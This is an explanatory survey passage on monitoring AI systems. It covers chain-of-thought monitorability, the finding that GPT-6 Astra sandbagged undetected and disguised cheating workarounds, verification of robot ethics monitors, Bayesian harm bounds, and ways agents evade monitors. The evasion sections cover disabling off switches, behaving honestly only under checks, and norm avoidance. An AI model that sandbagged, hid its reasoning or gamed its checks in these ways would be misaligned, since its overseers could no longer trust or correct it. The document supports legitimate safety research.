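A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

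Intervention tests have to account for the fact that a model may have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The hint then accounts for about 12 of the 18 answers. Under the scoring rule in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a monitor that attributes nine of the 18 to the hint scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. This rule alone would give full marks to a monitor that attributed every answer to the hint, so a test also has to count false alarms.

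Chance can distort these results. One model seemed to become harder to monitor in a sandbagging test as OpenAI trained it. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and that the test was counting honest mistakes as sandbagging the monitor had missed. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an intervention had a real effect and calculate the score from the other 40%. With this correction, there were too few valid cases from the later part of training to calculate a score.

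In these tests, monitors that can read the model's reasoning do much better than monitors given only its actions, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because its reasoning was shorter. It was sometimes empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

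In a few tests, Astra's reasoning did not clearly show what it was doing or why. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning without visibly using that opinion. On coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of code. Such reasoning is harder to monitor, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

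Monitors given only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra more often stated in its answers that it had relied on a hint. In another test, the monitors did better only because Astra was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors given both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Two abilities help explain why Astra might be harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing anything down. The other is *controllability*, which means following instructions about its reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid certain words. The table includes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The last row shows how long a person would need to solve maths problems that the model solves half the time.

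| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Problem length without written reasoning, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI warned that the last figure may be too high, because some of the problems might have appeared in Astra's training. AISI also didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

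OpenAI tested whether monitors could catch misbehaviour, mostly by instructing models to misbehave and hide it. When told to sandbag on a set of questions without being detected, Astra did so, and a specialised reasoning monitor caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. In one test, Astra wrote less merely because it had information that its reasoning was being monitored. Sabotage was easier to detect, and specialised monitors with the full record of reasoning and actions caught nearly all of it.

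A further test gave Astra secret maths problems to solve while it worked on software. The problems were hard enough to require written reasoning, and the monitor with the full record detected the secret work every time. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model could write down the reasoning it needs for a harmful plan without revealing the plan, just as someone plotting a revolution can keep a notebook of train times and egg prices without ever mentioning the revolution. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor was looking for any irrelevant maths, and a harmful plan may need only notes that look relevant to the job.

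### Should developers rely on reasoning monitors for now?

OpenAI continues to use monitors but depends on them less. Its main protection is the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended. Monitoring provides information and an additional layer of protection. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company relies more on monitoring and isolation during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

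This is reasonable as long as the evidence of alignment doesn't depend on the same monitors, but some of it does. OpenAI had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, so part of the decline could come from Astra writing less of what the monitor looks for. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection but accepts that it doesn't apply to tests of behaviour. In one such test, the models found a message board where other agents posted unauthorised instructions. Sol took one of the forbidden actions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

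A model's reasoning provides information that nothing else currently does. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's actions alone would not have revealed this, and anyone judging Astra by its good behaviour in tests needs to know it.

The main disagreement is about whether the decline will continue. Pachocki expects reasoning monitors to become harder to rely on because models do more of their reasoning while communicating with people and other agents, and developers have to supervise much of that communication. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without it. He still hopes that changes in training, or monitors that also read activations, can recover some of what has been lost.

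OpenAI is fairly confident that neither direct grading of the reasoning nor a change in architecture caused Astra's increased controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* considers the decline in monitorability too large for general progress to explain. It notes that Astra uses a little *recurrent depth*, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token and so allows more reasoning outside the text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. But a new design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that generates text by diffusion was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter reasoning.

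Developers could investigate the cause of a decline in monitorability by training models that differ in only one respect, such as recurrent depth or the amount of reinforcement learning. If removing one factor restored monitorability, the decline would be the result of a design choice that companies could reverse. If monitorability fell with every gain in ability, whatever the design, reasoning monitors would become less useful as models improved.

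Evaluators could also test the two claims on which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would base a safety argument: that a model can't do anything catastrophic without written reasoning, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous reasoning it does write. Tests of the first claim should use dangerous tasks with written reasoning switched off, because maths problems are only a stand-in for such tasks. For the second, evaluators need to measure detection directly, on long tasks in which the model has a reason to hide something. Measuring controllability is not enough, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

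OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for that limit when it released Astra, and outsiders would need one to judge whether a later model had crossed it.

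## How can the monitor itself be verified?

A host who relies on a restraining bolt needs a reason to trust it. Anderson's answer was a monitor small enough for someone to establish that it works correctly in all cases. But "works correctly" combines four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | How it can fail at the party | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules say what the host meant | The host bans wine for minors and forgets beer | Review by people, sample cases |
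| The monitor implements the rules | A programming error resets the automaton whenever the robot recharges | Proof |
| The monitor's picture of the world is accurate | The camera takes a tall fourteen-year-old for an adult | Measurements and tests |
| The intervention works | The arm stops only after the child has taken the glass | Proof about a model of the robot, and tests on the robot |

Proof is strongest for showing that the monitor's program implements its rule, because both are formal objects that engineers can compare completely. Engineers can also prove that an intervention works in a model of the machine, but only measurements can show that the real machine behaves like the model.

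Nobody can prove that a rule matches what the host had in mind, but a proof can show what the rules imply, for instance that the robot will sometimes be unable to obey both the rule about refilling glasses and the rule about speeches. The host can also compare the monitor's verdicts on sample cases with their own. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one such comparison, the ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Such a test covers only the dilemmas someone thought to include.

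### Model checking a consequence engine

De Giacomo and colleagues suggested model checking for trained policies, but the method suits monitors better. The model checker runs the monitor until it needs outside information, such as a label. It supplies one possible value and lets the monitor continue, then goes back and supplies the next, until it has covered every combination. If a combination leads to a violation, the checker reports the steps that led to it. For the alcohol rule, the automaton has two states and the labels have four combinations, so the checker has only eight cases to check.

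In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the consequence engine, the monitor that simulates a robot's possible actions and suppresses the harmful ones. The engine on the real robots scored each action with a weighted sum of distances, which is awkward to check. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a new version that uses logic to reason about "the severity of the outcome" (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018) and who suffers it. The new engine keeps the actions least bad for humans and then, among those, the ones least bad for the robot.

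Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine together with a small simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step. Each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

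They did prove a narrower property. If the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen. They had not necessarily expected this to hold for both people, since the robot might have to choose between them. It happened to hold because of the layout. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its path to the second person whenever both were in danger. The proof therefore gave no reason to think that the robot could handle two emergencies at once.

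A second tool calculated probabilities for the same model. The first person never fell and the second fell 71.875% of the time, so both survived in about 28% of runs and at least one survived in every run. In the physical experiments with two people in danger, the robot had saved both in 9% of runs and at least one in about 58%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid. The calculation was correct for the grid, but as a prediction it would have greatly overestimated the real robot's performance.

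They then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human or the robot falls into the hole, or a human or the robot collides with something. That makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. This result doesn't depend on a particular layout, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are right. It also doesn't cover what happens after the next action, because the engine looks only one action ahead.

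### From the grid to humanoid robots

The 2015 proof covered a program that Dennis and colleagues had written for the purpose, not the one that had controlled the robots. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They put an ethical layer on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and used a second NAO to stand in for a person. The layer simulates each task the robot proposes. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, the layer generates three points where the robot could step into the person's path.

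A decision module then compares the tasks using Asimov's laws, first by the person's distance from danger, then by whether the robot carries out its orders, and finally by the robot's own distance from danger. In the experiments, the robot intercepted a "person" who was walking towards a dangerous object, even when it had orders to go elsewhere.

Bremner and colleagues wrote the module as explicit rules in Python, the language used to control the robot, and built software to translate them for the model checker. The checker tried every possible answer to questions such as "which of these two tasks leaves the person further from danger?" For each of the three laws, it tested whether the module could ever choose a task that the law ruled out. The table shows how quickly the checker's work grew.

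| Tasks to choose between | Comparisons assumed consistent | States | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | No | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Yes | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The assumption of consistency rules out circular answers, in which task A is safer than B, B is safer than C and C is safer than A. The checker quickly found such a case, in which the module finds no best task and chooses none. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that distances in real space can't be circular. The assumption seems safe if all the comparisons use the same measurements, but the proof now depends on an assumption about the world. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a further monitor could watch for violations of such assumptions while the robot runs.

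The proof covers choices among three tasks, but the robot sometimes had to choose among five: two original destinations and three interception points. The result very likely extends to five, because consistent comparisons always produce a best task, though the model checker didn't verify this.

The proof doesn't cover how the robot works out which of two tasks is safer. The model checker takes the result of that comparison as an input. In the published paper, the formula for comparing tasks ranks them in the opposite order from the explanation beside it. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the robot behaved as intended. The same error in the robot's code would have made it prefer tasks that left people closer to danger, and the model checker would still have reported success.

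The proof also doesn't cover the distances at which a hazard counts as dangerous. Bremner and colleagues set the threshold for a person at 1.5 metres in most experiments. With a threshold of ten centimetres, the module would still formally obey the same laws, but it would let people walk almost up to the hazard.

Even a correct choice helps only if the intervention works. The robot protects the person by standing in the way, and its simulation assumes that people stop within half a metre of it. The second NAO was programmed to do so, but a person in a hurry might walk round the robot. Because of limits like this, Bremner and colleagues claim to show only that the robot acts for the right reasons, given its beliefs, not that it always does the right thing.

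### Why check the monitor instead of the whole system?

A small symbolic monitor depends on a few labels and comparisons, each with a few possible values. If a monitor has finitely many states, it is always possible to check them all given enough time, even though no algorithm can verify every possible program. The jump from 1,192 states to 1.7 million shows that the time needed can be a serious limit even for a module with a few rules.

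A learned system has far more possible inputs. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can try them all. Some tools can prove facts about a neural network without trying every input, for example that a small change in the input never changes the output by more than a certain amount. But a proof needs a formal statement of what the network should do, and nobody has a formula for which images show a fourteen-year-old.

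Separating the monitor from the object level therefore makes part of the problem manageable. If every serving action has to pass through the monitor, engineers can prove that the robot won't serve alcohol when the *minor* label is true, however complicated its learned policy is. The label itself could still be wrong. If a neural network supplies it, the proven monitor depends on an unproven component, but that component has a much narrower job that engineers can test separately.

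### When the world model is wrong

The algorithm that computes a shield keeps only actions from which the system can stay safe. If the algorithm contains no errors, the shield is *correct by construction*, so it needs no separate proof that its decisions follow from the rules. But this guarantee applies only to the world model that the designer supplied. In the corridor with the pit, for example, it no longer holds if the robot slides three cells at once, because the model allows for two at most.

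Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to allow for such errors. Suppose a policy is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then:

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the robot makes one decision per second during a three-hour party, or 10,800 decisions, and its model is wrong at most once in 10,000 steps. The formula then guarantees only that the chance of a safe evening is at least 34%. The real chance may be much higher, because most model errors do no harm. But to guarantee a 99% chance, the host would need a model that is wrong less than about once in a million steps, and evidence for that figure.

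Designers can make a model harder to contradict by including more behaviour than they expect to happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because human behaviour is too complicated to predict. The model includes everything a person might do, and the proof has to hold for all of it. The more behaviour the model includes, the less the monitor can allow, as with the robot that has to stay in the kitchen because a child might run into it.

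They also recommend checking the model while the system runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. This works when the first error does no harm. But if the robot's first unexpected slide takes it from cell 1 to cell 4, it lands on the ice and will slide into the pit in cell 5, whatever the backup does.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

A monitor can consider many world models instead of relying on one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that fits the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the result can be low even when the member who is right expects a disaster. If it always uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate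 the risk, but one eccentric member can stop it from ever doing anything.

Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise, which uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible. The monitor starts with a probability for each theory (its prior) and updates it from observations by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the observations well become more probable. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if:

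its probability ≥ α × combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it

The designers choose α between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the monitor more cautious.

Suppose the robot is about to serve wine to someone the guest list describes as an adult. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm | Share of the combined probability |
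|---|---|---|---|
| The guest list is right | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| The list is out of date | 25% | 5% | 26% |
| The children have swapped name badges with adults | 5% | 60% | 5% |

The average chance of harm is about 5%, so a monitor that used the average and rejected actions with a risk above 10% would allow the wine. With the same limit and α at 0.1, the cautious monitor drops the theory about name badges, estimates the risk at 5% and also allows the wine. With α at 0.03, it keeps that theory, estimates the risk at 60% and refuses.

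According to the main theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the monitor never underestimates the risk of any action. If the three theories were equally probable at the start and the host accepts a 10% chance that the monitor underestimates a risk (δ = 0.1), α must be below 0.033, so the monitor has to refuse. With a thousand equally probable theories, α would have to be below 0.0001.

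Unlike a probabilistic shield, this monitor doesn't need to be given the true model. But the theorem assumes that the true theory is on the monitor's list of theories, with a prior above zero. If the danger is, for example, that someone has poured wine into a juice carton, and no theory on the list includes this, the guarantee doesn't apply. The monitor also needs information about which outcomes are harmful, and has to calculate the probabilities of all its theories correctly.

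Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for the simpler case where observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. The monitor multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, and uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, this estimate is never too low. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent that learns and changes its behaviour isn't an unchanging source.

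The researchers tested both bounds in a small simulated game. In each round, an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so it had 1,024 theories about the list to consider. If a reward exceeded a limit, the game "exploded" and ended. The most rewarding actions were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 rounds, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

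With a very small α, the monitor prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a monitor that used the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The bound for independent observations was about as restrictive as a very small α.

So the cautious bound had no clear practical advantage over the average in this game. It offers a guarantee that the average lacks, but only at settings where the monitor allows very little. The result may differ where danger and reward don't coincide, because the monitor could then reject dangerous actions without rejecting the most useful ones.

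The experiment also shows why limiting each action's risk isn't enough. A monitor given the true theory still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

To use this method outside a game, researchers would have to estimate probabilities over theories far too large to write down, probably with neural networks. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of such networks as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates, and the theorem would not apply to those faulty estimates.

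### Guaranteed safe AI

The Bayesian monitor is one possible part of a broader programme that Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, call guaranteed safe AI. A system in this programme has three components besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure of.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
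- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

A shield already has all three for settings such as a corridor or a water tank. The proposal would extend them to AI systems that could do serious harm in open settings, using AI to help write the models and find the proofs. Using AI to find proofs is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so people can rely on that small program without trusting the AI that found the proof.

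"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. A plain-language specification interpreted by an opaque AI, as in a guard model, is at level 2 of 7. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties, such as the alcohol rule, are at level 3. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of that scale, and only the top three levels provide the strong guarantees that the programme requires.

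Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a system safe in a model moves the problem to whether the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to work directly on what could go wrong.

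Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, which suggests that such a picture is possible. Third, every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and writing them down at least lets people inspect them.

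The last reply convincingly defends explicit models, because someone who trusts a test also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the future will resemble the test. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can obtain a *useful* guarantee. A model that reflects the real uncertainty of an open setting might lead the verifier to approve almost nothing. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. A model good enough for one attack to succeed may not be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every plan. An AI can also do harm by accident because its model of the world is poor.

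The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means sequences on a fixed list, the proof needs a model of the machine but not of human biology. A proof that the machine can never make anything harmful would be much harder. They note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

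By 2026, researchers had computed shields for partly unknown environments with a stated level of confidence, and VeriGuard had combined a language model that writes small checking programs with a verifier that proves them correct. These methods reduce the work of proof, which was one of the main obstacles. But they don't supply a world model for agents that send emails and spend money, so most of the evidence about their monitors still has to come from tests.

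### Testing a learned monitor

For a guard model, engineers can measure how often it misses a violation. Suppose testers try 3,000 violations and the monitor catches them all. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a monitor with a low miss rate can easily get through 3,000 tests by luck. The usual bound is the rate *p* at which such luck would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

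The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most about one violation in 1,000. A single miss in the 3,000 tests would raise that bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. To show that the miss rate is below one in a million, they would need three million tests without a miss.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The "probably" matters because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles.

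The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks, and the monitor treats all versions of an attack alike, they have in effect run only about 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. Developers can also spoil the tests by correcting the monitor after each miss and repeating the same tests until it passes. The final score then mainly shows that they fixed those cases.

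The result also applies only to cases like the ones tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar, so a million safe miles this year might not predict next year's accidents. The problem is worse when someone is trying to defeat the monitor, because an attacker searches for violations that get through rather than picking them at random. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

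### Why most alarms can be false

Engineers also need to know how often an alarm is right, which depends on how common violations are. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These are the expected results for a million actions:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | about 5,000 |
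| No alarm | 5 | about 994,900 |

Only about 1.9% of the alarms are real, or one in 54. Even a good monitor can produce this result, because harmless actions are so common that a small error rate on them causes far more alarms than the harmful actions do. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million actions takes about 425 hours. Reviewers who dismiss 53 false alarms for each real one may also start to dismiss the real ones.

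Published scores for guard models can hide this problem, because test sets often contain many more violations than real traffic. On a test set in which half the actions are harmful, 99.5% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this monitor is right about 99.5% of real actions, while one that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99%.

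A cascade, in which a second monitor checks the actions flagged by the first, greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the second monitor clears 99% of the false alarms, confirms 95% of the real ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first's. About 90 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so nearly two-thirds are real. Missed violations rise from 5 to about 10. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on the harm. A company might accept them for rude emails but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

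Once a monitor is in use, its operators can easily measure false alarms, because they review the alarms. Misses are much harder to measure. In this example, reviewers would have to examine about 200,000 unflagged actions to find each missed violation. Operators can instead plant violations and count how many the monitor catches, which measures its miss rate for the kinds of violation they thought to plant.

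## How can a monitor be manipulated or disabled, and what protects it?

A monitor with correct rules can still fail if it relies on misleading information, if the system it watches learns to get round it, or if people change its rules or switch it off. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof deals with direct alteration, but an agent can also avoid or mislead an unaltered monitor.

### When an agent learns from being stopped

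Every intervention changes what a learning agent experiences. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring walking time, the average reward for the outdoor job is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to neglect the more important job. If the robot could disable its off switch, it would have a reason to do that too.

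Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy instead of an event in the world. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so. Two common learning algorithms differ in this respect because they estimate the value of an action differently:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
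- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

When someone shuts the robot down in the rain, the next action it actually takes is "shut down", which is worth nothing. Sarsa learns from that action, so it lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning uses the best action available outdoors, which is carrying a box, so the interruption doesn't lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also showed that Sarsa can be fixed by replacing the imposed action in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. They further proved that an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible, so great ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist being stopped.

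The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent can't do this if people always stop it at the same point, so the stop has to fail occasionally while the agent learns. Under one schedule that meets this assumption, the stop fails with probability 1/√n, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited that state. That is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. Designers can make these failures rarer but can't eliminate them. An occasional failure is acceptable in a simulator, but not when the robot is about to hand wine to a child.

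Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. PPO, which was used to train Pac-Man, is one of these methods. Orseau and Armstrong also thought that interruptions announced in advance might need a completely different solution.

### Four algorithms under one supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares how learning algorithms respond when a supervisor changes an agent's actions. In the main test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. An honest solution earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one extra point in either. Before allowing the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts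 the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

The table shows what each algorithm learned and the reward for its preferred choice. The last two columns come from two small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Preferred task | In the simulation | In the real task | Reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
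|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −3 | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −3 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 3 | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In all 100 training runs, this produced an agent that behaved honestly in the check and exploited the flaw in the real task, although nobody had programmed it to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly and so reveal it to the supervisor.

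An agent that ignores changes to its actions leaves its off switch alone, but the whisky test shows that it also fails to avoid damaging itself. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers need to separate the two kinds of change, so that the agent learns from the effects of whisky but not from a supervisor's interruption.

### Keeping the monitor's verdict out of training

The general defence against adaptation is to avoid training an agent on the verdicts of the monitor meant to catch its misbehaviour. An agent trained this way can learn to evade the monitor, even outside small test worlds. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. Training against a reasoning monitor carries the same risk.

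The reward-based restraining bolt seems to break this rule, because the monitor's verdicts determine its penalties. How much this matters depends on how accurate the verdicts are. If an automaton receives true labels, the agent can escape a penalty only by obeying the monitored rule as written. If a learned model supplies the verdict or the labels, the agent can also escape by finding cases the model gets wrong. A developer can therefore use one monitor for training and keep another, built differently, for supervision.

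Because of this separation, the developer can't use the second monitor's alarms to train the agent out of a bad habit, so the monitor has to keep stopping the same violation. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the host deleted every trip on which someone had to steady the robot's tray, the robot would learn only from trips that went well. The separation is also easy to lose by accident, because a developer who retrains an agent until the second monitor stops raising alarms is selecting for agents that the monitor doesn't catch.

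### Escaping a norm without breaking it

An agent can also avoid an intervention by making sure the norm doesn't apply, like the party robot that rings the service bell itself. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and describes a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. The tram earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds to make up the time. A monitor that checks only the speed, the limit and the timetable finds no violation.

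Alcaraz calls a norm *defeated* when an exception makes it inapplicable. Ignoring a defeated norm is acceptable in two situations:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal. For instance, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another legitimate goal by compliant means, and it couldn't have reached that goal without defeating the norm.

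Otherwise, the agent is avoiding the norm. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action would have made it less likely. The tram could have left on time, so it is responsible for being late.

The proposed remedy gives the agent a strict order of priorities. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises failures to comply with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises its reward, so the tram now leaves on time. In a second version, the agent also prefers a fully compliant route when one exists, so a car facing an obstacle takes a detour instead of driving on the pavement. A third makes allowance for agents that defeated a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal. Alcaraz tried these on six small cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while the three versions did so in four, five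 and six respectively.

These results show that the methods implement the definition, but they are weak evidence that the methods would work elsewhere. Alcaraz designed the cases to illustrate the definition, and each has a handful of states and no randomness. The evidence that the third version is better than the second comes from a single case, and Alcaraz accepts that people may disagree about the right behaviour there. The designers also have to specify which states count as goals, and the agent has to learn extra estimates for each norm. None of the versions handles two agents that trigger exceptions for each other.

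A monitor whose labels record who caused an exception can provide some protection without changing how the agent learns. In the party example, the rule that lets the robot move during speeches should depend on whether *a guest* rang the bell, not just on whether it rang.

### Misleading information and shared mistakes

If the party bolt relied on the robot for each guest's age, it would repeat the robot's mistakes. Monitors for language models often have this weakness, because they read text written by the agent or by strangers on the web. That text may be false or contain instructions that a monitor built on a language model follows by mistake.

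To protect a monitor from manipulation, designers can base its verdict on facts from a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can edit. For instance, a payments monitor can look up the recipient in the bank's records instead of accepting the agent's description. The monitor needs a connection to every such source, and this method doesn't help when no record contains the answer, such as whether a polite email is part of a fraud.

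A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the system it watches, or as another monitor, especially if both come from the same model or similar training data. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of violations. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of violations get past both. If half of the violations that one misses also get past the other, 2.5% get past both. If the monitors are copies of each other, 5% get past both, the same as with one monitor.

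Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe with a classifier, and the two seemed to make different mistakes. This suggests that it helps to combine monitors built in different ways, but the evidence is indirect, because two monitors can score most traffic differently and still miss the same attacks. A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same known violations and counting how many both miss.

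A second monitor also costs more to build and run. Using two monitors causes more false alarms if either can block an action alone, and lets more violations through if both must flag an action before it is blocked, as in a cascade.

### What an external filter can't guarantee

Most guard models are much smaller than the model they check, because a monitor of equal size would roughly double the computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this difference limits what a filter can guarantee.

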